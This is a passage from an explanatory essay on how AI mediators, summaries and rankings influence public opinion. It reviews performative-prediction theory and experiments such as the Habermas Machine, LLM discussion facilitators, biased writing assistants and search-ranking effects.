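An optimal model is also much harder to find than a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting the data and seeing whether retraining returns the same model. To check that a model is optimal, the developer has to know what data every other model would have produced. Few towns would let a mediator try a range of false estimates to find out. But the stability check has a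 weakness too, because the data a stable model produces never give its developer a reason to doubt it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

### Several stable points

The first town ends at 30% whatever figure the mediator publishes first, because a change in the published figure has the same, fairly weak effect on the town at every level. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general there can be more than one stable point.

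In a hypothetical town, half the residents would support the plan without a mediator. Changes in the mediator's published estimate of support have the largest effect near 50%, perhaps because campaigners work hardest when the result is in doubt. Each point of the estimate moves support by two points between 40% and 60%, and by half a point outside that range. Support is 30% if the mediator publishes 40%, and 70% if it publishes 60%. A graph of support against the estimate is a rough S, steepest in the middle, and the estimate matches the support it produces at 20%, 50% and 80%.

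Suppose the mediator's first survey of residents is off by a single point, and it then reports each result honestly:

| First estimate | Later estimates | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 48%, 46%, 42%, 34%, 27%, 23.5% | 20% |
| 51% | 52%, 54%, 58%, 66%, 73%, 76.5% | 80% |

A random survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so chance alone could decide whether this plan ends up with the support of a fifth of the town or four fifths. Publishing either figure would then produce the same figure every month. The estimate of 50% is also performatively stable, since publishing exactly 50% produces exactly 50%, but even a tiny error would move support away from it. "Stable" means only that retraining on the resulting data would return the same model, not that the town would return to that point after a disturbance.

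Palacio-Vera describes when this kind of self-fulfilling forecast is likely. His model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A saver who joins a bank run is a tracker, and a driver who avoids the road he expects others to take is a hermit. When there are plenty of hermits, a correct public forecast depends on understanding the situation, much as a private one would. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. A mediator's good record would then be evidence that residents trust it, but might be only weak evidence that it understands them.

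### Responses that jump

The 1954 theorem assumes a continuous response, but people often act on thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

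The original work on performative prediction includes an extreme case. Applied to the poll, everyone votes yes if the published estimate is 50% or lower, and everyone votes no if it is higher. No estimate is stable, because any estimate produces a unanimous vote that contradicts it. If the mediator keeps publishing the latest result, its estimate alternates between 0% and 100%.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can deal with jumps by choosing at random between several estimates. The result covers cases where predictions affect what people do but not the characteristics that the forecaster uses to predict it. In these cases, there is always an efficient method for finding predictions that match outcomes on average overall, within many chosen groups of people, and among cases that received similar predictions. The method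 needs about as much data as ordinary prediction and works however people respond. This answers Morgenstern's objection much more fully than the 1954 theorem did, because it provides a way to find the forecasts as well as a proof that they exist.

Perdomo then showed that such forecasts can be almost worthless. Imagine a town that follows the mediator nearly exactly. After an estimate of 50% or lower, support is one point above the estimate, and after a higher estimate, it is one point below. No single estimate is correct. But suppose the mediator flips a coin each month to choose between publishing 50% and 50.1%. Support is 51% after the first estimate and 49.1% after the second, so the average estimate and the average result are both 50.05%. By moving the two estimates closer together, the mediator can get arbitrarily close to passing every accuracy test that treats nearly identical estimates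 nearly the same. Yet its squared error on individual votes is about 0.25, the worst possible in this town. If it announced 0% or 100%, the error would be 0.01.

Perdomo concludes from this that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That would be terrible advice for a community's mediator, because it recommends talking a divided town into near-unanimity just to make the town easier to predict. The example is more useful as a warning about audits. Any number the mediator published would have come within a point of the outcome, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from its accuracy about what residents wanted before they read it.

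Farina and Perdomo extended the use of randomness to any response, including cases where predictions change people's characteristics as well as their behaviour. Their result concerns regret, the total loss of the models a developer has used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. They proved that if a developer runs any such algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each prediction, the mixture is performatively stable to within the average regret. With squared error, the developer can achieve this by retraining on all past data instead of only the latest.

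Using a mixture also avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that when the response is too strong for the retraining theorem to apply, finding one is as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient general method. The mixture result also covers several mediators influencing the same people, as long as each uses a no-regret algorithm.

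In the town that always contradicts its estimate, a mediator that starts at 40% and then publishes the average of all past results gives estimates of 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%, gradually settling around 50%. Its developer would have no reason to switch to another fixed estimate, but the town still votes unanimously for the plan whenever the estimate is 50% and unanimously against it whenever the estimate is a little higher. Stability in this sense describes the developer's position, and the community can keep swinging back and forth.

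The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. For squared error on a single estimate, Farina and Perdomo's bound on average regret is (ln T + 1)/T. After 100 polls, the bound is about 0.056, nearly as large as the difference between honest reporting and announcing zero in the first town. A council that polls monthly needs more than eight years to hold 100 polls.

### When opinion has a memory

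In the basic framework, people have no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, they respond to each model as if it were the first. Residents who have read the same mediator's reports for years are unlikely to respond that way.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed a simple way to include the past, in which the data move only part of the way toward the current model's distribution:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

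Here α is the share of the distance covered in each round, and we set it to 0.2 for the first town. When the mediator publishes 40%, support moves toward 35% but covers only a fifth of the distance, so it falls to 39%. If the mediator keeps reporting each result honestly, support falls to 38.1%, then 37.3%, and after a year of monthly polls it is 32.8%. It still ends up at 30%, but no estimate is ever wrong by more than one point, and an organiser would probably attribute such a small monthly change to ordinary drift. Real drift may also occur, and Lee and Zrnic have studied a version in which part of the data comes from sources that the model doesn't affect.

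Farina and Perdomo showed that no-regret algorithms still work however the data depend on the history of models. Over time, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss than the algorithm on the data that actually arrived. That comparison takes the history as given, so it doesn't show what residents would have wanted if the mediator had published something else in the first year, or nothing at all.

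### Good predictions and bad outcomes

The framework compares models with one another and usually leaves out the option of using no model. In the first town, support would be 40% without a mediator, but the definitions of stability and optimality don't use that figure. The mediator could keep support at 40% only by publishing an estimate of 50%, ten points too high. So unless it stops publishing estimates, it has to choose between reporting the town's opinion accurately and leaving that opinion unchanged.

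Accuracy isn't a reliable guide to whether a prediction did any good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts that a patient will probably return soon after discharge, so staff arrange extra care that prevents the return, and the prediction turns out wrong because it helped. When the other predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, so the prediction is right but may have caused the death.

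A developer can add other goals to the loss. Perdomo mentions a loss that rewards a model for bringing about a particular outcome instead of predicting it. If the town's mediator had to maximise support for the plan, it would publish a prediction of 100%, and support would rise to 65%. The mathematics works as well for this goal, or for the opposite goal of defeating the plan, as it does for accuracy.

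Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute about what to do with this freedom. Some people welcome the influence of predictions when it leads to good outcomes, while others try to model people's reactions and counteract them. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi objects to both approaches because the first lets the modeller's values undermine the model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The choice is often easy for a hospital, since nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. A town's residents have no such agreement about their main street. A poll would normally settle the matter, but here the result is 15%, 30%, 40% or 65% depending on what the mediator publishes, so someone has to decide which of those preferences should count.

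## Influence through summaries and group statements

The town's mediator in the last examples published a single number, but most mediators in use write prose. A paragraph has no simple response curve like R(p), so researchers have had to measure its effect on opinion by experiment.

The best-documented experiments tested the Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes tests with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers collected their data in 2023 using Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, so a current mediator might change opinions more than this one did.

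### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads these opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements meant to represent the whole group.

A reward model then takes each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts. The developers trained it on earlier participants' rankings. They split these rankings into pairs and fitted the model to them using the rule from the first section, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. This training seems to have mattered more than size, since the small reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that was given only instructions.

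The system then runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots. It counts them by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and picks any draft that beats all the others. If the majorities form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the weakest one. For the 100 members whose majorities cycled between plans A, B and C, it would ignore C's 60–40 win over A, the narrowest of the three, and choose A. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this method, which is useful when one model has written them all.

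Participants rank the winners of several such elections themselves, and each then writes a private critique of the top statement. The system uses the critiques to draft and select new statements, and the participants vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. They preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, credit the simulated election with most of the system's success, but they describe two ways it could be unfair. The reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The developers also took no special steps to make the drafts varied, so even a fair election could be held among 16 drafts that all omit the same point.

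Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what people had said.

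### Opinions before and after

The developers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse. They didn't train it to change anyone's mind, but minds changed anyway.

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Across three sets of groups, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One member of a group of five changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise of about eight points is equivalent to roughly one extra person joining the larger side for every five discussions. In the first set, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

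Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. When another 372 participants rated one another's opinions instead of a group statement, agreement in their groups did not change. However, these participants also skipped the critique stage, and writing a critique might itself bring people closer. Human mediators may have a similar effect to the AI's. An exploratory analysis found about the same convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. A good joint statement therefore seems to draw people together, whether a person or an AI writes it.

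The machine's advantage is that it can write one in seconds, for any number of groups.

Participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These rounds must overlap, so in at least a quarter of all rounds, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the machine's text to their own. The statement may have expressed the same view better, but people don't always notice when their views change.

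Opinion moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The larger side grew in 29–32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20–26%. Minority members made up 29% of the average divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques, which exceeded it. An audit of the text alone would therefore have missed the overall shift toward the majority.

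The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in a consistent direction:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
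| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum and national pride, a majority ended up supporting a position that most participants had not supported before the sessions, so a government that followed the assembly would have received different advice afterwards.

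All the groups used the machine, so these figures show the total change in opinion and not the induced shift. Nobody knows how the same 200 people's opinions would have changed if they had talked without a mediator. The researchers took the second measurement straight after the sessions, so the figures don't show how long the changes lasted.

### Did a slant in the statements cause the shifts?

When separate groups all shift in the same direction, the cause could be arguments that persuade people wherever they come up, or a slant in the mediator the groups shared. Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation and concluded that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

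The researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, which let them place each opinion and group statement on a line from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree". A group's bias score was the share of its statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion. They then checked whether more people switched to agreeing in groups with higher scores. The estimated slope was positive but not statistically significant (b = 0.11, standard error = 0.07, p = 0.152).

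The estimated slope implies that a group whose statements all leaned toward agreement would gain 11 more converts per 100 members than a group whose statements all leaned away. If slant had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence of an effect by the usual standard.

The estimate isn't good evidence of no effect either, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. At the top of that range, a mediator whose statements all leaned toward agreement would win over about 12 more people per 100 than one whose statements were evenly split. Support for easier asylum entry rose by 12 points. The data are compatible with slant having caused none of that rise, or nearly all of it if almost every statement on asylum leaned the same way.

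The test compares groups with one another, so it could miss a slant that reached every group equally. If every statement described the case for asylum seekers in warm, specific prose and the case against in flat generalities, for example, all the groups might shift and none would stand out.

The measure is also rough. A statement just past the group's middle opinion counts the same as one far beyond it. When the researchers placed participants' own written opinions on the line, the positions accounted for only 41% of the variation in how those people had rated the question. Random error in a measure like this usually pulls the estimated slope toward zero. Some kinds of framing also don't show up on the line. A statement about the main street could sit halfway between yes and no but mention the cleaner air and leave out the bus stop.

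The test is evidence against a crude version of the worry, in which the machine gave people one-sided statements and they moved toward them. It can't support the researchers' flat denial. Even a perfect result wouldn't have ruled out influence, because a mediator with no slant can still change what a community wants. An entirely fair statement can induce a shift by bringing together the views of five people who would otherwise have continued to disagree.

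### Training on opinions the machine has already moved

In these experiments, people wrote their opinion on each question before they saw any statement about it, so the statement could not influence that opinion. A town that used the machine on the same issue every year would lose this protection, because residents would write their opinions in the second year after reading the first year's statement.

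Endorsement of an AI mediator's summaries and group statements can rise because the mediator gets better at describing what people think, or because people's views shift toward what it writes. In performative prediction, the first is called learning and the second steering. A developer who sees only the endorsement ratings can't tell them apart.

Suppose a group rates a proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Its average rating is 3.5, and members typically sit 1.5 points away from that. Each year the mediator writes a statement 0.2 points more favourable than the group's current average, and each member moves 30% of the way toward it. If m is the average, a member at x moves to

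x + 0.3(m + 0.2 − x)

The average then rises by 0.06 points a year, while each member's distance from it shrinks by 30%.

| Statements read so far | Average rating | Typical distance from the average | Typical distance from the next statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3.80 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 4.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

After nine statements, the group has crossed from mild opposition to mild support. An auditor who compared each statement with the group's opinions at the time would find the same 0.2-point discrepancy every year and miss the total shift of more than half a point. Endorsement would rise throughout, because each statement is closer to everyone's opinion than the last one was. Real groups wouldn't converge this completely, since people also read the news and argue with their neighbours, but the drift needs only a small, consistent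 slant and a mediator that starts each year from the opinions it helped shape the year before.

Retraining would add a second problem. Participants preferred the final group statement to their own words two thirds of the time. If a developer recorded those preferred texts as people's opinions and trained the next version on them, about two thirds of the training data would be text the mediator wrote.

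Tessler and colleagues did not run this loop, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested how readily people adopt an AI's answer on a simpler task. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their own answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed. Deferring to the AI was fairly sensible, because the researchers had told participants that it was trained for the task. People have less reason to defer on asylum policy, although someone with no settled opinion might do it anyway.

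Some critics object to endorsement as a goal even without any retraining. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named the machine, never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it sets out their disagreement fairly, without agreeing with all of it. That is probably true of some participants, but it doesn't explain why so many changed their ratings of the issue itself.

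### Experiments with a no-mediator group

Later experiments have directly compared group discussions with and without AI mediation. In the main study of *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 675 people in groups of three chatted for five minutes at a time about how to divide a budget between three charities. The groups' answers helped determine how the researchers shared out real donations. Each group had one round with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

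Neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed. But both changed where the money went. The share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising AI than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the other AI. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it involved 18 comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators, so one or two striking results could have occurred by chance. However, both of these differences had p < 0.001, which makes them hard to dismiss as chance.

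Nobody had told the AI to disfavour that charity. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. For example, one person might casually type "60/30/10?", and a summary might then list it as a proposal, which the others would have to answer. In this way, even an accurate summary can affect the result.

Participants liked having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but participation did not become more balanced. With the summarising AI, people sent 14 messages per round instead of 15, and the AI wrote nearly 60% of the words. A developer who trained a facilitator on participants' ratings would be rewarding it for making people feel included, and would have no signal that it was also changing where money went.

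Satisfaction can also rise when people don't get what they want. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had an AI interview people about their experiences and built a display that let others explore those experiences. Among 181 participants, those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Approval of the process is therefore a poor test of whether a mediator has tracked anyone's preferences, though the effect may still be a benefit, because a democracy needs losers to accept results.

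A deliberately one-sided summary has a clearer effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Either kind of summary moved attitudes toward its side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to give the average reader of a favourable summary a more favourable attitude than about 60% of the people who saw none.

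The favourable summaries had no detectable effect on support for actual policies, while the unfavourable ones lowered it by nearly as much as they lowered attitudes. Favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. This fits the earlier suspicion, raised about the town's car parks, that a mediator can shape opinion most on questions that residents have hardly considered.

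An AI can affect a discussion without supplying any arguments. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 participants in 391 groups. Before a group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to separate what they knew from what they assumed and to imagine how an opponent would reason. Others reflected alone with written instructions or watched an unrelated video.

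The chatbot groups' discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality. This result calls for some caution because the researchers used the same language model to run the chatbot and to score the discussions, although they checked a sample of the scores by hand. People who used the chatbot changed their minds after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral, but it was the only other participant in the conversation where those opinions changed.

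AI systems can also affect agreement without acting as mediators. According to *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), a few AI participants sped up a group's agreement without redirecting it, but a high proportion of AI participants warranted more caution. Outsiders may be unable to distinguish the resulting consensus from any other.

### Minority opinions in large summaries

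The Habermas Machine gave minorities their full weight in groups of five, where it predicted each member's vote and every member had a chance to object. A summary of a whole town's comments is usually written without predicting each person's vote or giving everyone a chance to object.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this kind of summary. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, had 18 language models summarise them, and trained a program on people's ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured a given opinion. For their main test of minority views, they gathered two more sets of 1,000 opinions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each contributor whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

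People who answered yes, meaning they believed their view was unusual, got lower scores from every model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The overall scores of the 18 models ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, so the gap on tariffs could be as large as the difference between the best and worst models.

The researchers then used software to pick out opinions that were actually unusual, such as valuing tariffs for restarting conversations about race. The average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with almost zero for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Summaries seem to neglect both people who feel alone in their views and people whose reasons are rare. These are mostly different people, since fewer than one in ten belonged to both groups.

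The scoring program's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.48. Some of the self-described minority also wrote hesitantly, and a comment like "I'm not sure" gives a summary little to include. A page-long summary can also be fair without covering one person's view as fully as a view held by 400 people. Still, the pattern held under both definitions and across nearly all the models, so a single measurement flaw is unlikely to explain it.

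In their follow-up on the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues accept that it might produce short, bland statements if it had to satisfy very large groups. They propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, then across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process much easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

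It might be hard on scattered minorities, however. In the first section's example, 30 residents cannot walk from the nearest bus stop. If the organisers assign seats at random, about 74 tables will have none of them, 23 will have one, and three or four will have more than one. At nearly every table where the problem comes up, one person will raise it with nine others who don't share it. If the table's statement leaves it out, it will not reach the later rounds. The organisers could seat the 30 together, but only if they already knew about the problem.

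A summary that leaves out a view misreports what residents think, and it can also change how other residents vote. Some who have no trouble walking might have voted against the closure if the summary had mentioned the bus stop.

### Help with writing the opinion itself

All these systems start from what people write, and people now often write with AI. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and most did not notice the bias. Their attitudes shifted as well.

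In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The writing assistant ran on GPT-3, now a very old model, and offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers had not finished working out their own ideas by then, so they judged the suggestion and built on it instead.

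Topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. A writer could therefore take up a suggested topic without using the suggested wording. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

People often leave AI-written versions of their opinions unchanged, even when they can edit them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers then asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. The editing rate stayed below 30% whether the model had worked from a full paragraph by the participant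 or only a rating on a scale. Participants who had given only a rating usually accepted the reasons the model gave for it.

The paragraphs may have been good guesses, or people may have accepted anything close enough. In either case, a town that collected such paragraphs would give its mediator some reasons that came from a language model. If the organisers then compared opinions before and after the summary, they would count that earlier influence as part of residents' original opinions.

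## Influence through ranking and selection

An AI mediator can influence a community by choosing which ideas people see, even if it writes none of them. In Warren County, residents wrote the ideas themselves, but the average resident voted on only about 3% of them, and the software chose which. Since residents could only support ideas they saw, these choices could affect how much support each idea received.

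Even when everyone gets the same list, people start at the top and many stop before the end. If the list shows how many votes each idea has, they may take a high count as a sign that the idea is good. Their votes then affect the next ranking, so an idea that happens to start near the top can collect enough votes to stay there.

Designers may rank by popularity in the hope that good options will attract support early and then become easier for everyone else to find, as *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains. This works only to the extent that early support reflects quality rather than luck.

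### A false chart that partly came true

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with an online market where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. Others entered one of eight separate copies of the market, called worlds, and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

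All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so large differences between their hits would mean that something besides quality affected success. Success became more unequal and harder to predict when people could see the download counts, and more so when the researchers also listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality only partly explained how well a song did.

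Only one version of a town exists, so if a car park behind the library comes top of the town's list, nobody can check whether it would have come top in other versions too.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity chart in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. They then let the counts update as people continued downloading. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. The full chart did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs climbed back, but popularity matched the songs' appeal less closely than before, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

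The counts don't seem to have changed anyone's taste. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed data from the original market and separated the choice of which song to try from the decision to download it after listening. Other people's choices affected only the first step, partly through where each song appeared on the page. People apparently used the counts to find songs worth hearing, but felt no need to conform after listening.

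Early votes can affect written comments too. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a discussion site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave more than 100,000 comments an initial upvote, an initial downvote or no vote. Comments that began with an upvote attracted more upvotes. Those that began with a downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel them out. On a town's forum, supporters of an idea could therefore give it a lasting advantage by voting early, while opponents who downvoted it early might achieve little.

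### Whether a better proposal catches up

The best songs recovered from a poor start, and *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how that can happen. If enough people ignore the chart and choose the best song, it rises, which leads more people to choose it, until it takes the lead.

Krumme and colleagues' two steps suggest when to expect this on a list of proposals. The support that a proposal gains each day is

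support gained = people who read it × share of readers who support it

Suppose a city's residents can choose between two plans for a bus route. Half of those who read plan A support it, and 60% of those who read plan B support that one. But A went online earlier and has a 55-vote lead, so it is listed first. B's support rate is 1.2 times A's, so B can catch up only if A gets less than 1.2 times as many new readers as B.

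| Daily readers of A and B | Votes A gains | Votes B gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 and 100 | 54.5 | 60 | B draws level after ten days |
| 120 and 100 | 60 | 60 | A keeps its lead of 55 |
| 200 and 100 | 100 | 60 | A's lead grows by 40 a day |

The readership in the first row comes from an experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025). In it, 432 people in the US saw lists of ten articles about the same event, in random order, and were asked to open one. Each position drew about 9% more clicks than the one below it. If all ten articles had been equally appealing, the top one would have received about 14% of the clicks and the bottom one about 7%.

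This bias is mild, and B can overcome it given time. Songs have no deadline for finding an audience, but a city votes on a fixed date. If the vote came after a week, A would still be ahead, and the city would choose its bus route based on a lead that was about to disappear.

The city could avoid this by ranking each plan by the share of its readers who support it. B would then move to the top once enough people had read both plans to distinguish 60% support from 50%. This requires the mediator to record who saw each plan, which a simple vote count leaves out. *COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that suggest people to follow. If the system shows a group fewer opportunities, it also records fewer successes for that group, and retraining on those records can reinforce the gap.

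### Search results and undecided voters

The download chart changed which songs people heard. A ranking of arguments can also change what people think, because someone who reads five articles for one side and none for the other learns only the first side's arguments.

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India. Participants researched candidates with a search engine, and the researchers controlled whether the top results favoured one candidate or another. They found that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that nobody showed awareness of it.

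The 20% is a proportional increase. If 50 of 100 undecided voters preferred a candidate before searching, 60 did afterwards. In a town of 1,000 voters with 100 undecided, those ten changes of mind would turn a 509–491 defeat into a 501–499 win.

Later experiments found similar effects. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries for three experiments, and their replication produced a shift of 39%. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (2024) cites more than a dozen other full or partial replications. It also reports that the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias in one early experiment shifted further than everyone else. They may have trusted the computer's ranking so much that they took its bias as evidence that the favored candidate was better.

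These experiments probably overstate what a ranking could do in a national election, where voters also hear from the other side. The shifts may also fade. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, which tested the order of YouTube videos, had no follow-up and so couldn't measure how long the changes lasted. It notes that the effect could be larger outside the laboratory, because people may see the same bias many times before they vote. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) found that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. For a question such as where to put a car park, the mediator's list may be the only thing most residents read, in which case the experiments would predict its effect better than they do for a national election.

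### Why the large feed experiments disagree

Experiments on social media feeds, which rank posts for people every day, have found weaker and less consistent effects than the search experiments did.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. But over three months, the change had no significant effect on their polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

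In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, while the recommendations were evenly split for others. The fourth experiment compared sequences of videos that grew more extreme with sequences that did not.

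The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had very little effect on their attitudes. The first video, which participants did not choose, did affect the attitudes of moderates. So the videos could persuade some people, but a modest change in the recommendations had little further effect.

An experiment on X did find political effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

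| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current news, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off made no significant difference to any of these attitudes. That comparison had three times as many people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

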